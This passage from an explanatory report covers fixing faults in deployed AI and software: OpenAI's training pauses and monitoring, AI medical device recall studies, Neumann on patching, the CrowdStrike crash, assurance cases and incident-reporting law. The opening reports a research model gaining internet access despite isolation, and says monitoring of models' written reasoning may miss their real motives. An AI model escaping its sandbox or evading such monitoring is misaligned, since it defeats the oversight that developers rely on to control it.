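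OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened the test environments and extended its monitoring. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI used smaller runs first to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards.

Under the new procedure, the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the run unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, so a model could continue for up to an hour. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, and such overheads are likely to slow development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also relies partly on models' written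 reasoning, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes does not always describe their motives accurately.

The August measures included stronger isolation from the internet. A month later, a research model still gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The two incidents may have had different causes, but the August measures had left at least one route to the internet open. OpenAI then removed all live internet access from frontier training. Banning all live access is simpler than deciding which connections to allow, so it is easier to check.

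### Recalls of AI medical devices

In US medical regulation, a recall can mean removing a product or correcting it where it is. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices.

- 109 of the recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors.
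- 79 (43.4%) happened within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared through the same route.
- 108 (59.3%) were still unresolved when the study ended in November 2024, and 20 of these had been open for more than three years.

A company may finish a repair before the FDA closes the file, so an unresolved recall doesn't always mean the fault is still there. The study also left out software updates that manufacturers didn't label as recalls, so it misses many corrections. Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that the US health department said it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

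Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled (odds ratio 2.8, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Trials might have found some of the faults before hospitals were using the devices, but this association doesn't prove that a trial would have prevented the recalls.

Few recalls of AI-enabled medical devices seem to have come from faulty updates. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined the causes of 162 recalls. Manufacturers attributed 68 to software design and only seven to software changes or how those changes were controlled. They were still investigating another 37, and updates may have introduced some of the faults they classified as software design.

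*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng et al., 2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. Of the 43, 12 had reports of problems with use and 11 had reports of software problems. If clinicians are using a model for the wrong patients, retraining it won't help, and the manufacturer may instead have to change the instructions or the screen, or restrict who can use it.

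### Neumann's criticism of patching

A patch is a correction that a supplier sends out for software already in use. Neumann argued in 2004 that the industry relied too heavily on patches. Suppliers keep finding flaws, writing corrections and hoping that these don't create new flaws. Customers have to install them promptly and in the right order, at the risk of breaking programs that worked before. Neumann wanted better design to make patches rare. He thought that managing them more efficiently would leave the underlying problem unsolved, and cited a comparison by the computer scientist Jim Horning. Drivers once had to know how to patch an inner tube, but modern tyres go years between punctures, which is better than a very efficient way to patch them.

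Since some flaws will always remain, Neumann also recommended "design for patching". This includes dividing a system into modules, so that a correction affects as little of the system as possible, and preparing for rollback.

Neumann's 2023 *Communications of the ACM* column, *Computer-Related Risks and Remediation Challenges*, discusses problems that no patch can solve, such as online fraud, privacy violations for targeted advertising, and companies that value short-term profit over stability. Similarly, new software would do little if managers pressed the hospital's pharmacists to review orders too fast. Neumann suggests legal limits on harmful uses, better education about whole systems, and a change in culture. He warns against oversimplifying, and the column has no evidence about how well these measures would work.

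In the same column, Neumann also criticises Southwest Airlines for repeatedly failing to upgrade old software before a breakdown across its whole network, so he isn't arguing for leaving systems alone. Delay is riskiest for security flaws, because attackers can study a published patch to find the weakness it repairs. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry malware used that flaw to spread around the world and disrupted about a third of England's health service trusts. Trusts that had installed the patch were protected against this method of attack.

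### The CrowdStrike update

A protective update can do more damage than most attacks. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike updated Falcon, its program for detecting intruders on customers' computers, with a file for recognising a new kind of attack. The file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including many in hospitals and airlines.

The failure happened because the new file used 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing value, it read memory outside the list of inputs and crashed Windows. Earlier files of this type had worked because they accepted anything in the 21st position. A checking program should have rejected the new file, but it also had a fault.

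CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but many of the computers that had already crashed couldn't stay on long enough to download a correction. Staff had to restart them by hand in a special mode and delete the file. A rollback therefore needs a way to reach systems that the update has already disabled.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, but it sent the file that crashed 8.5 million computers to everyone at once. If it had tried the file on 1% of those computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company later began releasing such files in stages too, and gave customers more control over when to receive them.

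Staged release removes much of the conflict between speed and caution. WannaCry's victims had two months to install the patch, and testing it on a few computers for a day would hardly have increased their risk. When attackers are already using a flaw, a hospital may have only hours, but it can still install the patch on a few computers first and block the vulnerable connection on the rest.

### What a repair does to an assurance case

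Even a successful repair can weaken a system's assurance case, because some of the evidence describes the system before the repair. In change-impact analysis, engineers identify every claim that relies on evidence about a changed part, then decide whether that evidence still applies.

Suppose the clinic that uses pounds began sending patients to the hospital after the audit of 150,000 orders. The hospital has now corrected the record search, and its engineers are reviewing their claims.

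| Claim | Effect of the repair or the fault | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The dose checker passes no dose above the maximum for the weight it receives | The proof still holds for numbers, but the checker can now receive "unknown" | A proof that "unknown" blocks the draft |
| The checker receives weights in kilograms | Engineers inspected and tested the old search | A new inspection, and tests with pounds, kilograms and missing units |
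| At most 20 orders in a million use a weight wrong enough to hide an overdose | The audit didn't include this clinic | An audit of the clinic's converted weights |
| The pharmacist misses at most one overdose in 20 | The screen now shows converted weights, and the old trial didn't test wrong ones | A new trial with wrong weights on the new screen |
| At least 999 requests in 1,000 lead to a correct order in time | Missing units now stop some requests | A count of stopped requests |
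| Staff can order urgent medicines when the network is down | The ward laptops still hold copies of the old weights | New copies on every laptop, and a drill |

Only the first two claims concern the software that exchanges weights. An engineer who retested only the search and the checker would miss the laptops, which could still produce an overdose during the next network failure.

The audit takes longer than the repair. Suppose 1% of orders, or 10,000 in every million, use the clinic's weights, and the hospital checks 300 converted weights at random and finds them all correct. The true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 wrong weights per million orders, when the hospital allows only 20. If it checked 1,500 and all were correct, the maximum would fall to 20, but that would leave no room for errors elsewhere. Until it has enough evidence, the hospital could keep weighing these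 patients on the ward.

The repair could also make the assistant less reliable. If a fifth of the clinic's records have no unit, the assistant will stop two requests in every 1,000. Unless staff can weigh those patients quickly enough, the assistant will miss its target of 999, even though it is safer. The better solution is to make the clinic record a unit with every weight, which requires no change to the hospital's software.

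Some evidence remains valid after the system is changed. If a comparison of the installed files shows that the dose checker hasn't changed, the hospital doesn't need to repeat the proof for numerical weights. Evidence about who can read patient records also still applies if the search has no new permissions.

The fault is also a reason to doubt other claims. Nobody had asked which unit the clinic used for weight, so perhaps nobody asked about the units for height or the strength of liquid medicines either. The engineers should check those units even though the repair didn't affect them.

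### Rules for changes and incidents

For medical devices, the FDA's predetermined change control plans let a manufacturer do part of this analysis in advance. A plan includes the expected changes, their tests, and an assessment of benefits and risks. The assessment should cover the combined effect of the changes, the kind of effect that caused the problem with OpenAI's update to GPT-4o. The FDA completed its nonbinding guidance on these plans for AI at the end of 2024 (TechTarget's *Public companies linked to 92% of AI medical device recalls*).

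These plans suit improvements that a manufacturer expects to make, such as retraining a program with more images, but are less useful for unexpected faults. A plan for the hospital's assistant might allow a new version of the language model but not mention pounds, so the repair would fall under the ordinary rules for changes.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems who have reason to think that a system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the organisations that distribute and use it. If the system is dangerous, they must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities. After a serious incident, they must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The hospital's technicians would have a similar reason to keep a copy of the old search.

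Under the EU AI Act, providers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died, and two if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. These duties were to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but amendments that EU legislators agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

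California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours. Both laws are mainly about catastrophic risks, so an overdose on one ward would not normally count as a reportable incident.

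A short reporting deadline lets a regulator warn others while a fault is still causing harm, but the report will often be incomplete. OpenAI released, assessed and withdrew its GPT-4o update in about five days. A report after 72 hours could have included little about the cause, whereas one after 15 days could have described the whole remediation. Waymo took several weeks to find and correct the first cause of its school-bus violations, and another cause appeared two months later. A regulator therefore needs a second report after the company rechecks the corrected system, giving the number of recurrences and the amount of use in which the fault could have recurred.
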